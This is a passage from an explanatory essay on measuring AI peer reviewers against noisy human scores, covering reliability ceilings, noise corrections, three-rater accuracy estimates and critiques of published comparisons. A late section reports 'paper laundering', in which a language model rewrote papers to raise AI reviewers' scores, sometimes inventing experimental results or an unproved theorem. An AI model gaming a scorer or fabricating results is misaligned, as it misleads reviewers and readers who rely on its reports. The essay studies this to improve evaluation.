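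The choice of r greatly affects how good an AI looks. The ceiling against one reviewer is 0.71 if r is 0.50, but 0.54 if r is 0.29. An AI that correlated with individual reviewers at 0.50 would have reached 71% of the higher ceiling or 93% of the lower one. At 71% it has plenty of room to improve, while at 93% it is nearly perfect at predicting what reviewers as a whole would think.

A similar calculation works for accept and reject decisions, with a few more assumptions. Suppose each committee forms an overall judgement of each paper, these judgements follow a bell curve, and a committee accepts every paper above a fixed bar. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, the two committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average and disagreed on 23.0%. The model reproduces these figures if the committees' judgements correlate at 0.56. Beygelzimer and colleagues measured similar correlations, 0.575 and 0.586,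 between the committees' average scores, which is some reason to trust the model.

A perfect judge of consensus quality would then correlate with one committee at √0.56, or about 0.75. If it also accepted 22.7% of papers, it would disagree with the committee on about 17% of all submissions.

| Compared with one NeurIPS 2021 committee | Share of papers with different decisions | Share of the committee's accepted papers that it would reject | Kappa |
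|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that rejects every paper | 22.7% | 100% | 0 |
| A second committee | 23.0% | 50.6% | 0.34 |
| A perfect judge of consensus quality | about 17% | about 38% | about 0.51 |

A perfect judge would have disagreed with the committee on about 150 of the 882 papers in the experiment, or about 17%. It would have rejected more than a third of the papers the committee accepted, and an author whose paper was among them might reasonably have thought the AI was broken. Excluding withdrawn papers raises the disagreement rate to about 20%.

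Percentage agreement barely separates a perfect reviewer from one that rejects every paper. The perfect reviewer agrees with 83% of human verdicts, while the one that rejects everything agrees with 77%, the same as a second committee. Kappa separates the three much better.

A judge that knew the consensus quality of every paper could agree with the committee slightly more than 83% of the time by being stricter. Noise pulls a paper's expected score towards the average, so the committee is more likely to reject than accept a paper that is only just good enough. Under the same model, the judge would maximise agreement by accepting only about 16% of papers, and would then match the committee's verdict on a little under 84%. Training an AI to agree with verdicts would therefore teach it to reject some papers that it had correctly identified as good enough.

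### Correcting a correlation for noise

Researchers can also use the ceiling to estimate how well an AI would do if the human scores had no noise. They divide the AI's correlation with the human scores by the ceiling, which is the square root of those scores' reliability. If an AI correlates at 0.40 with single reviewers whose reliability is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. This estimates how closely the AI tracks consensus quality, with which a typical reviewer correlates at 0.55.

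The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* recounts how it angered the statistician Karl Pearson, who had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers on both physical and mental traits. Spearman corrected the figure for mental ability to 0.8. Pearson replied that the formula must be wrong because it could give correlations above 1. He added that if two of Spearman's observers correlated at only 0.22, Spearman must have used "the most incompetent observers". Reviewers at modern machine learning conferences also correlate weakly with one another.

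Spearman answered the first complaint by saying that small samples could produce impossible values. He also accepted that the correction covers only what he called accidental errors, which vary at random from one measurement to the next, and not regular errors, which recur. If reviewers consistently overrate a certain kind of paper, dividing by the square root of the reliability won't reveal it.

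Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* also cautions that the correction doesn't improve the scores themselves and that corrected correlations aren't comparable with uncorrected ones. A paper that corrected its AI's correlation to 0.73 and then compared it with the raw 0.30 between humans would greatly exaggerate the AI's advantage. The correction should also remove only the humans' noise. If the AI scores the same paper differently each time, that inconsistency is a real defect, unless its developers plan to average several runs in practice.

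An automated system can score far below the ceiling even when the ceiling is low. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tested automatic estimates of how safe streets look to pedestrians. A single person's rating had a reliability of only 0.14, lower than most figures for peer review. Averaging several ratings per image raised the reliability to 0.525 and the ceiling to 0.74, but the estimates correlated with the averages at only 0.26, or 35% of the ceiling. Noise in the ratings accounts for some of the gap between 0.26 and a perfect correlation, and the system's errors account for most of the rest.

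The estimate of reviewer reliability has to come from the same kind of papers as the AI's score. Reviewers agree less on papers of similar quality, so a ceiling calculated from all submissions would be too high for a test that used only accepted papers.

### How many papers a test needs

Noise also makes small differences very hard to detect. Suppose two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.31, as the NeurIPS 2021 data imply, and an AI's scores correlate with a reviewer's at 0.28. The AI is then slightly worse than a reviewer, because its scores correlate with consensus quality at 0.50 and the reviewer's at 0.56.

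The standard way to compare two correlations transforms each one so that its sampling error no longer depends on its size:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The transformed values are 0.288 and 0.321, a difference of 0.033. With n papers in each of two separate groups, the standard error of this difference is about √(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error. That requires roughly 14,500 papers in each group. The total, 29,000, is more than NeurIPS received in 2025.

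Testing the AI and the human on the same papers reduces the number of papers needed, because an odd verdict from the reviewer they're both compared with affects both correlations. If the AI also correlates with the second reviewer at 0.28, the number falls to about 11,000. Using separate groups again, but with the average of three reviewers as the standard, reduces it to about 6,600 papers per group, though each paper then needs at least three reviews.

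Detecting a large difference takes far fewer papers. About 170 in each group are enough to tell an ordinary reviewer (0.31) from a perfect judge of consensus quality (0.56). A test on a few hundred papers can therefore show that an AI is much better or much worse than a reviewer at predicting the consensus. It can't show that the two are equal, so a finding of "no significant difference" on 200 submissions is only weak evidence that they are.

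### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The correction for noise assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate. With three raters, we can drop that assumption and estimate each one's accuracy without knowing the right scores.

Return to Ana, Ben and the AI reviewer, and suppose that they have now scored a large number of papers. Let a, b and c be their correlations with consensus quality. If their errors are independent, Ana and Ben correlate at ab, Ana and the AI at ac, and Ben and the AI at bc. Multiplying the AI's two correlations and dividing by the correlation between Ana and Ben leaves only the AI's accuracy:

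c² = (ac × bc) / ab

Suppose Ana and Ben correlate at 0.30, Ana and the AI at 0.45, and Ben and the AI at 0.36. Then c² is 0.45 × 0.36 / 0.30 = 0.54, so the AI's correlation with consensus quality is 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.61 for Ana and 0.49 for Ben. The AI has the highest correlation of the three, and we can calculate this without knowing any paper's consensus quality.

Earth scientists use this formula to check their instruments. *Extended triple collocation* (McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2014) applied it to wind measurements from buoys, satellites and a weather model, none of which gives the true wind. The paper used more than 30,000 sets of three matching measurements and cites a recommended minimum of about 500. Peer review would probably need more than 500 because its correlations are much lower. With 500 papers, the correlation of 0.30 between Ana and Ben has a 95%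 confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.38. That uncertainty alone could put the AI's estimated accuracy anywhere from 0.65 to 0.87.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a related method for categories in 1979, which could handle verdicts such as "contains a serious error" and "doesn't". It starts with a provisional answer for each paper, such as the majority verdict, and uses these answers to estimate how often each reviewer misses an error and how often they report one that isn't there. It then recalculates the probability that each paper contains an error, giving more weight to the reviewers who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps, using the new probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the estimates barely change.

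The introduction described a human who judges 70 of 100 papers correctly and two AI reviewers, one correct on 90 and the other on 60, that each agree with the human on 66. We can extend this example by adding a second human who is also 70% accurate and assuming that every reviewer is as accurate on flawed papers as on sound ones. A reviewer's margin is their share of right answers minus their share of wrong answers, which is 0.4 for each human and 0.8 for the better AI. When errors are independent, the rate at which two reviewers agree minus the rate at which they disagree equals the product of their margins.

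The two humans agree on 58% of papers and disagree on 42%, a difference of 0.16. The better AI agrees with each human on 66%, a difference of 0.32. The formula gives the AI a squared margin of 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so its margin is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%, the correct figure. The calculation requires a second human because agreement with only one isn't enough to determine the AI's accuracy. It must also assume that reviewers are better than chance, because three reviewers who were always wrong would agree as often as three who were always right.

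### When the raters share errors

The less accurate AI breaks the independence assumption. It made many of the same mistakes as the first human, so the two agreed on 66% of papers, rather than the 54% expected from independent errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to the second human's, those two agree on 54%, and the formula gives these results.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
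| AI reviewer | 60% | 70% |
| First human | 70% | 90% |
| Second human | 70% | 60% |

All three estimates are wrong. The AI and the first human appear to confirm each other, so the formula overrates both and underrates the second human for disagreeing with them.

Reviewers who use language models could cause this problem in practice. If Ana began drafting her reviews with the AI and the correlation between their scores rose from 0.45 to 0.60, the AI's estimated accuracy would rise from 0.73 to 0.85, even if the AI's scores stayed the same.

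Two AI reviewers are even more likely to share errors. In a sample of 60 ICLR papers, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between scores from a GPT model and a Claude model. The GPT scores correlated with human scores at 0.26, and the Claude scores at 0.12. If the errors in all three sets of scores were independent, these figures would imply a correlation of 1.03 between the GPT scores and consensus quality, which is impossible. A sample this small could produce such a value by chance, but the two models also tend to raise similar points in their written reviews, so shared errors are a likely cause.

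Most failures of the Dawid–Skene method's assumptions won't produce an impossible answer, and with only three reviewers there is no other way to detect them. With two possible verdicts, the method has to estimate seven numbers: the share of papers with errors, and two error rates for each reviewer. Three reviewers can produce eight combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply only seven independent numbers, leaving none to test the assumptions.

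A fourth rater makes some checks possible. When McColl and colleagues replaced one satellite product with another, the estimated accuracy of the buoys and the weather model should have stayed the same, but it shifted by more than sampling error could explain. They attribute the shift to slight violations of the assumptions. Someone testing an AI reviewer could swap Ben for a third human and see whether the AI's estimated accuracy changes. This would reveal an error that the AI shares with Ben alone, but not one that it shares equally with every human.

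*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a more cautious method that sets bounds on accuracy instead of estimating it exactly. If two humans are independently right 70% of the time, both are right 49% of the time, so they must agree at least that often. The average human's accuracy therefore can't be higher than the square root of the rate at which humans agree. The rate at which the AI agrees with a human reference serves as a lower bound on the AI's accuracy. If that lower bound is above the humans' upper bound, the AI is better than the average human. Using this method, Xu and colleagues found that several models were very probably superhuman at classifying the sentiment of a text and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

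Peer review is too noisy for this test to work well. The NeurIPS 2021 committees agreed on 77% of papers, so a committee's accuracy could be as high as √0.77, or 88%. To pass, an AI would have to agree with the reference on more than 88% of papers. But under the bell-curve model, even an AI that knew the consensus quality of every paper could agree with a single committee on only about 84%. A conference would need to combine the judgements of about three committees before that AI could pass.

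The lower bound also assumes that when the humans are wrong, the AI is more likely to be right than to make the same mistake. This may not hold for an AI that has learned to imitate reviewers. Suppose an AI copied every verdict of the 70% accurate human in the example above, and that human is the reference. The AI would agree with the reference on 100% of papers. The two humans agree on 58%, so their accuracy could be at most 76%. The method would therefore certify the copy as superhuman, but not the AI that is right 90% of the time, which agrees with the reference on only 66% of papers.

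### Noise and shared error

Everything so far has measured accuracy against consensus quality. But the consensus can be wrong, and the model can include this by splitting consensus quality in two:

score = truth + shared error + noise

Truth here means what the scores are supposed to measure, such as whether the paper is correct. Shared error is the part of the consensus that is unrelated to truth, such as a preference among reviewers for needless equations.

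Suppose truth accounts for 0.20 of the variance in a single reviewer's scores, shared error for 0.10 and noise for 0.70. Two reviewers' scores then correlate at 0.30, as before. We can compare an AI that knows what reviewers as a whole would think with one that knows the truth.

| | Correlation with one reviewer | With the average of three | With the average of unlimited reviewers | With the truth |
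|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another reviewer | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| AI that knows the consensus | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| AI that knows the truth | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The AI that knows the truth scores lower than the AI that knows the consensus in every comparison with humans. It loses marks wherever the consensus is wrong, which is where a better reviewer would be most useful. Adding reviewers removes noise but widens the gap between the two AIs, from 0.10 against one reviewer to 0.18 against an unlimited number. With two humans and either AI, the three-rater formula gives the same figures as an unlimited number of reviewers, because it treats the error that the humans share as part of the target.

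If reviewers share enough error, an infallible AI can look worse than an ordinary reviewer. In this model, that happens when the share of the consensus variance that reflects truth is smaller than the correlation between two reviewers. For example, if reviewers correlate at 0.30 and less than 30% of the consensus variance reflects truth, an infallible AI would agree with a reviewer less than a second reviewer would. Shared error probably isn't that large for judgments of mathematical correctness, but it might be for predictions of a paper's importance.

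A conference can reduce noise by recruiting more reviewers, but adding reviewers won't remove an error they all make or show how large it is. The same correlation of 0.30 could come from scores with no shared error or from scores that contain only shared error and noise.

Measuring shared error requires evidence whose errors have different causes from the reviewers' errors. Nutrition researchers face a similar problem when they ask people what they eat, because a questionnaire and an interview about the previous day both depend on memory and honesty. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* reports that studies using the three-rater formula in this field often take a biological marker as the third measurement. A blood test also has errors, but they don't come from people forgetting what they ate.

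## What does it show when an AI reviewer's scores match human scores?

In the fairest published comparisons, AI reviewers predict a human reviewer's score about as well as another human does. This means they are roughly as good as one reviewer at judging consensus quality, which is a low standard. Other comparisons use the wrong human figure, or a measure on which an AI could do well without reading the papers.

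### One reviewer's score against another's

In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng describe the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which searches for related work before it writes a review. It rates a paper on seven dimensions, such as originality, clarity and the soundness of the experiments, and combines the ratings into an overall score. Jiang and Ng chose the weights that best matched human reviewers' scores on 150 submissions to ICLR 2025. On 147 other submissions, the AI's score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, while the scores of two human reviewers had a correlation of 0.41.

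This comparison is fair because both figures are correlations with a single reviewer. It suggests that the AI is about as good as an ordinary reviewer but far from perfect, since a perfect judge of consensus quality would score about 0.64. But the sample is only 147 papers, so a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.55. The AI could therefore be clearly worse or clearly better than a reviewer.

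Fitting the weights to human scores makes the match less impressive, because the AI learned from those scores how much reviewers care about each dimension, whether or not they are right to. If reviewers overrate originality, the AI's score will also give it too much weight. But 0.41 is more than twice the correlation that Baumann and colleagues found between reviewers at the next year's ICLR, using scores from before the authors replied. Jiang and Ng don't say when their scores were recorded. If they are final scores, the human reviewers had already read one another's reviews and had a chance to converge. Matching them would then be more impressive, because the AI didn't have that help.

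*PRAIB* (2026) reports a similar result using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two reviewers. GPT-5's agreement with human reviewers was 0.36 at ICLR and 0.26 at NeurIPS, compared with 0.34 and 0.24 among the humans.

These results don't extend to AI reviewers in general. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) tested several models on the same 50 ICLR papers. One model's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.62 and another's at −0.01. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), one system's correlation with human reviews fell from 0.358 for NeurIPS 2024 to 0.169 for ICML 2025, while a second system's rose from 0.328 to 0.439.

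How well an AI reviewer's scores match human scores also depends on the wording of the prompt. Hatzel and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 five different prompts. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.276 with the best prompt, but at only 0.180 on average across all five. They chose the best prompt using the same papers, so 0.276 is probably slightly too high. Even with a fixed prompt, the score varied across three runs for 37% of papers.

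### One expert or the average of two?

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, built a system that writes research proposals and used language models to grade them. To check the grades, they had two experts score 50 proposals. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56. The scores of the best three of the five AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. They describe these levels as comparable and conclude that AI judges are a reasonable proxy for experts.

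But an average is easier to predict than a single expert, so the right comparison is with a third expert who is trying to match the same average. If any two experts correlate at 0.56 and their scores have a variance of 1, the third expert's covariance with the average is 0.56. The standard deviation of the average is

√((1 + 0.56) / 2) = 0.88

so the third expert would correlate with the average at 0.56 / 0.88, or about 0.63. All of the AI judges fall below that.

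We can also convert the AI judges' figures into correlations with a single expert or with the consensus.

| | With one expert | With the average of two | With the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Best AI judge | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Third-best AI judge | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Perfect judge of consensus quality | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The best AI judge comes close to an expert, and with only 50 proposals the difference could easily be due to chance. A correlation of 0.59 in a sample that size has a confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.75. But choosing the best three of five judges after seeing their results makes them look better than they are. The AI judges might be as good as a third expert, but this test doesn't show it.

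The same mistake is easy to make when comparing studies. The 0.62 in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* is a correlation with an average, so it isn't directly comparable to the Stanford reviewer's 0.42. If Jiang and Ng had compared the Stanford reviewer with the average of four human reviewers, the expected correlation would have been about 0.56.

### Being close without being informative

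Some studies measure how far the AI's score is from the human score, instead of whether the two rise and fall together. *Style over Substance?* (2026) does this for 504 ICLR 2026 papers. For each paper, it sets aside one human reviewer, averages the other reviewers' scores, and measures how close the AI and the held-out human each come to that average. On this measure, 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the score and the average are at opposite ends of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the average than the held-out humans did (0.882 against 0.835), while GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) were further from it.

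Claude's lead may be weak evidence of good judgement, because giving every paper the same typical score can also beat a human on a measure like this. Suppose that reviewers correlate at 0.18, as at the same conference, and that the average comes from three of them. In units of one reviewer's variance, the average squared error is then about 0.45 for the constant guess and 1.09 for the held-out human. The typical error of the constant guess would be about 0.64 times the human's, and the guess would score about 0.89, slightly better than Claude.

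If reviewers correlated at 0.41, as in Jiang and Ng's sample, the constant guess would score about 0.86 and Claude would beat it. Claude's scores contained some information about the papers, since they predicted the conference's decisions with an AUC of 0.71. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

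Matching the average human score can make an AI reviewer's ranking of papers agree less with the human ranking. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) tested several prompts with four models on 7,083 ICLR papers. One prompt told the models to score lower and gave them past scores for reference. It brought their average score closest to the human average but reduced the rank correlation with human scores.

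In Hatzel and colleagues' study of 984 computational linguistics papers, guessing the same score for every paper was more accurate than using GPT-5.4. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 was off by 0.71 points on average, while a constant guess of 2.5 was off by 0.64. The human figure was 0.17, but that seems implausibly low. For rejected papers it was just 0.04, even though the scale moves in half-point steps and the correlation between reviewers was only about 0.4. One possible explanation is that the calculation compared human scores with averages that included them, so a paper with a single review would have an error of zero.

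The correlations in this study are also a problem, because Hatzel and colleagues compared the AI's score with whichever human score was closest to it, which they call the best match. Choosing the closest score creates a correlation by itself. On accepted papers, which had two reviews on average, GPT-5.4 appeared to beat the humans, with a correlation of 0.317 against 0.210. But if two reviewers correlate at 0.21 and an AI generates random scores with the same average and spread as theirs, its scores will have a correlation of about 0.40 with the closer of the two, despite having zero correlation with either reviewer individually. The effect is weaker for an AI that is always harsher than the humans, because the closest reviewer is then nearly always the harshest one.

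Most rejected papers had only one review, so the AI could be matched only to that review. On rejected papers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.233 and the humans 0.408, although the human figure comes from only 26 papers. The overall scores, 0.276 for GPT-5.4 and 0.312 for the humans, average the accepted and rejected papers, so they probably make GPT-5.4 look closer to the humans than it was.

### Predicting acceptance

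Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, present the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine learning papers from the idea to the finished manuscript. In its automated reviewer, the model o4-mini writes five reviews of a paper and then acts as an area chair to accept or reject it. They compared the reviewer's decisions with ICLR's and concluded that it performs about as well as humans.

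Their human figures come from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, where they treat one committee's decisions as the right answers and the other committee as the reviewer being tested. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0.5. They also report the F1 score, which is high if a reviewer finds most of the accepted papers without accepting many others. The rows for accepting everything follow from the share of papers that ICLR accepted in each sample.

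| | Balanced accuracy | Raw accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| AI reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Rejecting everything, same papers | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Accepting everything, same papers | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| AI reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Rejecting everything, same papers | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
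| Accepting everything, same papers | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The AI's F1 scores are well above the human one, and Yamada and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant. But accepting every paper would also have beaten the humans on F1. F1 rises with the share of papers the conference accepted, which was 35% and 44% in the ICLR samples used for the AI and 27% in the NeurIPS sample used for the humans. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two sets of papers could explain the AI's higher scores.

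The AI does poorly on raw accuracy because it is very lenient. On the older papers, it was right no more often than an AI that rejected everything. It would have accepted about 58% of the older papers and 66% of the 2025 ones, far more than ICLR did. Much of this leniency doesn't show in balanced accuracy, because a reviewer can make up for accepting too many bad papers by missing fewer good ones. A conference with limited space couldn't use these decisions without raising the threshold for acceptance.

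Balanced accuracy is still the best of the three measures, and the AI matches the human committee on it. Matching a whole committee would be a better result than matching one reviewer. But the AI and the committee judged different papers at different conferences. The study also treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the two are comparable. On the 2025 papers, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points either way, while the committee was only 16 points better than chance.

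An AI that can separate accepted from rejected papers may be much worse at separating good papers from excellent ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with the decisions on 300 ICLR papers and warns against assuming that success at the first task implies success at the second. *Beyond Imitation* found a correlation close to zero between AI and human reviews within at least one group of papers with the same outcome. The human committees at NeurIPS 2021 also did badly at separating good papers from excellent ones.

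### Human scores help to make the decision

Using conference decisions as the standard, which seems more objective than using individual scores, gives human reviewers an unfair advantage because the area chair read their reviews before deciding. If a reviewer wrongly gives a paper a very low score and the area chair rejects it as a result, the reviewer appears to have predicted the decision correctly.

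In Jiang and Ng's test, a single human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the AI's score. They point out that the comparison is uneven because the human score influenced the decision. To estimate how much that matters, suppose a conference accepts 32% of papers, ICLR's acceptance rate in 2025, by choosing those with the highest average of four scores, and that any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.41.

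| | Correlation with the average of the four scores | Expected AUC | AUC that Jiang and Ng report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four reviewers | 0.75 | about 0.86 | 0.84 |
| An equally good reviewer whose score doesn't count | 0.55 | about 0.76 | 0.75 (the AI) |

The fifth reviewer is as good as the other four but looks much worse, because the average doesn't include that reviewer's noise. The expected gap between the fifth reviewer and the other four is about as large as the gap between the AI and the humans. Jiang and Ng's AI could therefore be as good as a human reviewer despite its lower AUC, and its correlation of 0.42 is consistent with that.

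Baumann and colleagues made a similar comparison using 8,015 papers from ICLR 2026 that had at least one human review and at least one that a detection tool labelled as AI-generated. The average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI score. They attribute the difference to AI reviews being too similar to one another.

The influence of scores on decisions favours the humans less clearly here, because reviewers had submitted the AI-written reviews as their own, so area chairs saw those scores too. But the human average probably drew on more scores. ICLR papers get about four reviews each, and if the AI-written ones were spread at random, the papers in this comparison would have had about 2.5 human reviews and 1.4 AI-written ones on average. Averaging more scores reduces noise, and those scores also make up more of what the area chair sees.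 Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC gap shrinks from 0.112 to 0.047, with 0.798 for humans and 0.751 for AI.

The smaller gap is probably not due to chance, because the two confidence intervals don't overlap, but it may not reflect the models' abilities. Area chairs may have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated. The detection tool analyzes only the text, so some reviewers may have chosen the score themselves and had a model write the justification. Reviewers who have a model write the whole review are also probably not among the most careful. The result is good evidence that the AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026 predicted decisions less well than the others, but weaker evidence about what a well-designed AI reviewer could do.

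### When AI wrote the "human" reviews

AI-written reviews also distort the human figures that researchers compare AI reviewers with. The detection tool's labels for ICLR 2026 seem fairly reliable. Baumann and colleagues found 58 cases in which authors publicly accused a reviewer of using AI. The tool had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and 2 as fully human.

This contamination can make an AI that is worse than a human look better than one. Suppose that two genuine human reviewers correlate at 0.18, while an AI reviewer correlates with humans at 0.15 and with other AI reviewers at 0.49. These numbers are close to what Baumann and colleagues measured. Now suppose that AI wrote 21% of the reviews that a researcher counts as human, the share that the tool found at ICLR. If AI and human scores have the same average and spread, the AI's correlation with the "human" reviews is

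0.79 × 0.15 + 0.21 × 0.49 = 0.22

The correlation between two "human" reviews stays at about 0.18. About a third of pairs contain one AI review, which lowers the correlation slightly, and about 4% contain two, which raises it slightly. The AI now seems to agree with humans better than humans agree with one another.

Banning AI doesn't solve the problem. Baumann and colleagues report that ICML 2026 put hidden watermarks in papers to catch reviewers who broke its ban, and flagged about 1% of all reviews. The watermarks probably missed many violations, because 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted in Dudík's survey to using a language model. Some of them may only have polished their writing, though.

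Researchers could use reviews from before 2022, when language models couldn't write a plausible review. But newer models may have been trained on those papers and their reviews, so their scores could partly reflect memorized outcomes. Yamada and colleagues tested their reviewer on 2025 papers for this reason. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.66, which may reflect memorization of the older papers or chance. A clean test needs recent papers and reviewers who can be shown to have worked without AI, and such reviews are becoming harder to collect.

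### Does agreement between AI reviewers count as evidence?

If human scores are such a poor standard, one alternative is to check AI reviewers against one another. AI reviewers agree with each other more than humans do. In Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 ICLR papers, the scores from the two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correlated at 0.49.

Two reviewers may agree because both are accurate or because they share a bias. The text of the reviews offers some evidence of shared bias. Baumann and colleagues measured the similarity of reviews by converting each one into a list of numbers that reflects its topics and wording. Reviews of different papers ought to have little in common, yet their average similarity was 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.47 for human reviewers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers.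 Accuracy alone would lead reviewers to make the same criticisms of different papers only if those papers had the same weaknesses.

Much of this similarity may arise because every AI review in the experiment followed the same prompt and format. Among the reviews that people submitted to ICLR 2026, the average similarity between different papers' reviews was 0.486 for AI-written reviews and 0.467 for the rest, a much smaller gap than in the experiment. Similar wording also doesn't prove that the judgements are similar or wrong.

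AI reviewers can also disagree widely with each other. Agents4Science was an experimental conference in which AI systems both wrote and reviewed the papers (Stanford HAI, *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*). Three AI systems reviewed its 315 submissions. *Can AI replace human paper reviewers*, a blog post whose author had AI tools do most of the analysis, compares these reviewers to film critics who give the same film two, four and six stars. But Baumann and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.48 between the three systems.

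These two findings are compatible because correlation ignores differences in harshness. In the ICLR sample, GPT-5.1 gave papers an average of 7.3 out of 10, Claude gave 6.1 and human reviewers gave 4.3. A paper's chance of acceptance would depend heavily on which model reviewed it if the conference used a fixed score cutoff, but much less if the conference ranked the papers. The more serious problem is what causes the 0.49. It could be a bias that the models learned from similar training data or something true about the papers that human reviewers tend to miss, and collecting more AI scores won't settle which.

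Baumann and colleagues argue that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when their scores are averaged, while models tend to make the same ones. They see this as a reason to prefer human reviewers even if each one is less accurate. The argument holds for random errors, but people share biases too, and scores alone can't show whether people or models share more.

### Raising the score without improving the science

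Another way to test a reviewer is to change a paper in ways that shouldn't affect its score. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper's source file and an AI review of it, then asked it to rewrite the paper to get a higher score, without running any new experiments. They call this paper laundering, and it cost about 25 cents per paper. Across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model, with 60 papers each, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

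A rise of 0.45 is small next to the disagreement between human reviewers, whose personal opinions typically moved a score by 1.1 points at NeurIPS 2014. But authors can't choose which way a reviewer's opinion will go, and averaging several reviewers' scores reduces its effect. Laundering a paper, by contrast, raises its score on average, and it did so with all three AI reviewers tested.

Baumann and colleagues read five of the rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some of the others were fabrications. One paper had gained a section of invented experimental results and another a new theorem with no proof. Both papers had become less trustworthy while their scores went up. Rewriting may still have improved some papers, since clearer papers deserve somewhat higher scores and one gained a reasonable discussion of the risks of its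 method. No human reviewers scored the rewritten papers, so we don't know whether people would have been harder to fool.

Hatzel and colleagues found a weaker effect. They used Qwen-3.6 to run ten rounds of reviewing and rewriting on their own set of papers. For comparison, they also had the model score unchanged papers repeatedly.

| Instructions to the rewriting model | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
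|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 27% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 22% |
| Similar to Baumann and colleagues' prompt | 31% | 25% |
| Anything, including invented results | 36% | 28% |

A comparison with unchanged papers is essential. The first row shows that 27% of them scored higher when reviewed again, so cosmetic rewriting helped only an additional 9% or so of papers. Allowing the model to invent results didn't work any better. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model rarely made full use of this permission, or that the invented material introduced contradictions that the reviewer then penalised.

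Gaming matters most when AI reviewers assess work written by AI. Yamada and colleagues used their automated reviewer to score papers written by the AI Scientist, and found that papers by newer models scored higher. The papers may well have improved, but newer models are probably also better at writing in a style that AI reviewers score highly. We can't tell from the reviewer's record on human-written papers how much of the rise comes from style.

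An AI reviewer that fails a test like this could still be more accurate than a human on papers whose authors haven't tried to manipulate it, but it would be risky to use where authors, or the AI systems writing the papers, benefit from a higher score. Passing would show much less. An AI that calculated each score from the paper's submission number would pass, because it would give a paper the same score every time, however it was rewritten, even though the score would be unrelated to the quality of the research.

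## Can experts judge the criticisms instead of the verdicts?

Experts can judge individual criticisms, and this tests an AI reviewer better than comparing its scores with human ones. Two experts who disagree about whether a criticism is true can often settle it by checking the paper. Experts agree much less about whether a true criticism is important, and the most impressive result for AI reviewers depends on judgements of importance.

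### What the scientists rated

Kim and colleagues chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, across the physical, biological and health sciences. For each paper, the journal had published the reviews and the authors had posted the manuscript from before review, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers. The three AI reviewers used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the sites that host the published papers.

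The researchers split up to three human reviews of each paper into separate criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 human and AI criticisms of papers close to their own fields. They first decided whether each criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated, and any slight doubt counted against it. If it was correct, they rated the criticism as significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

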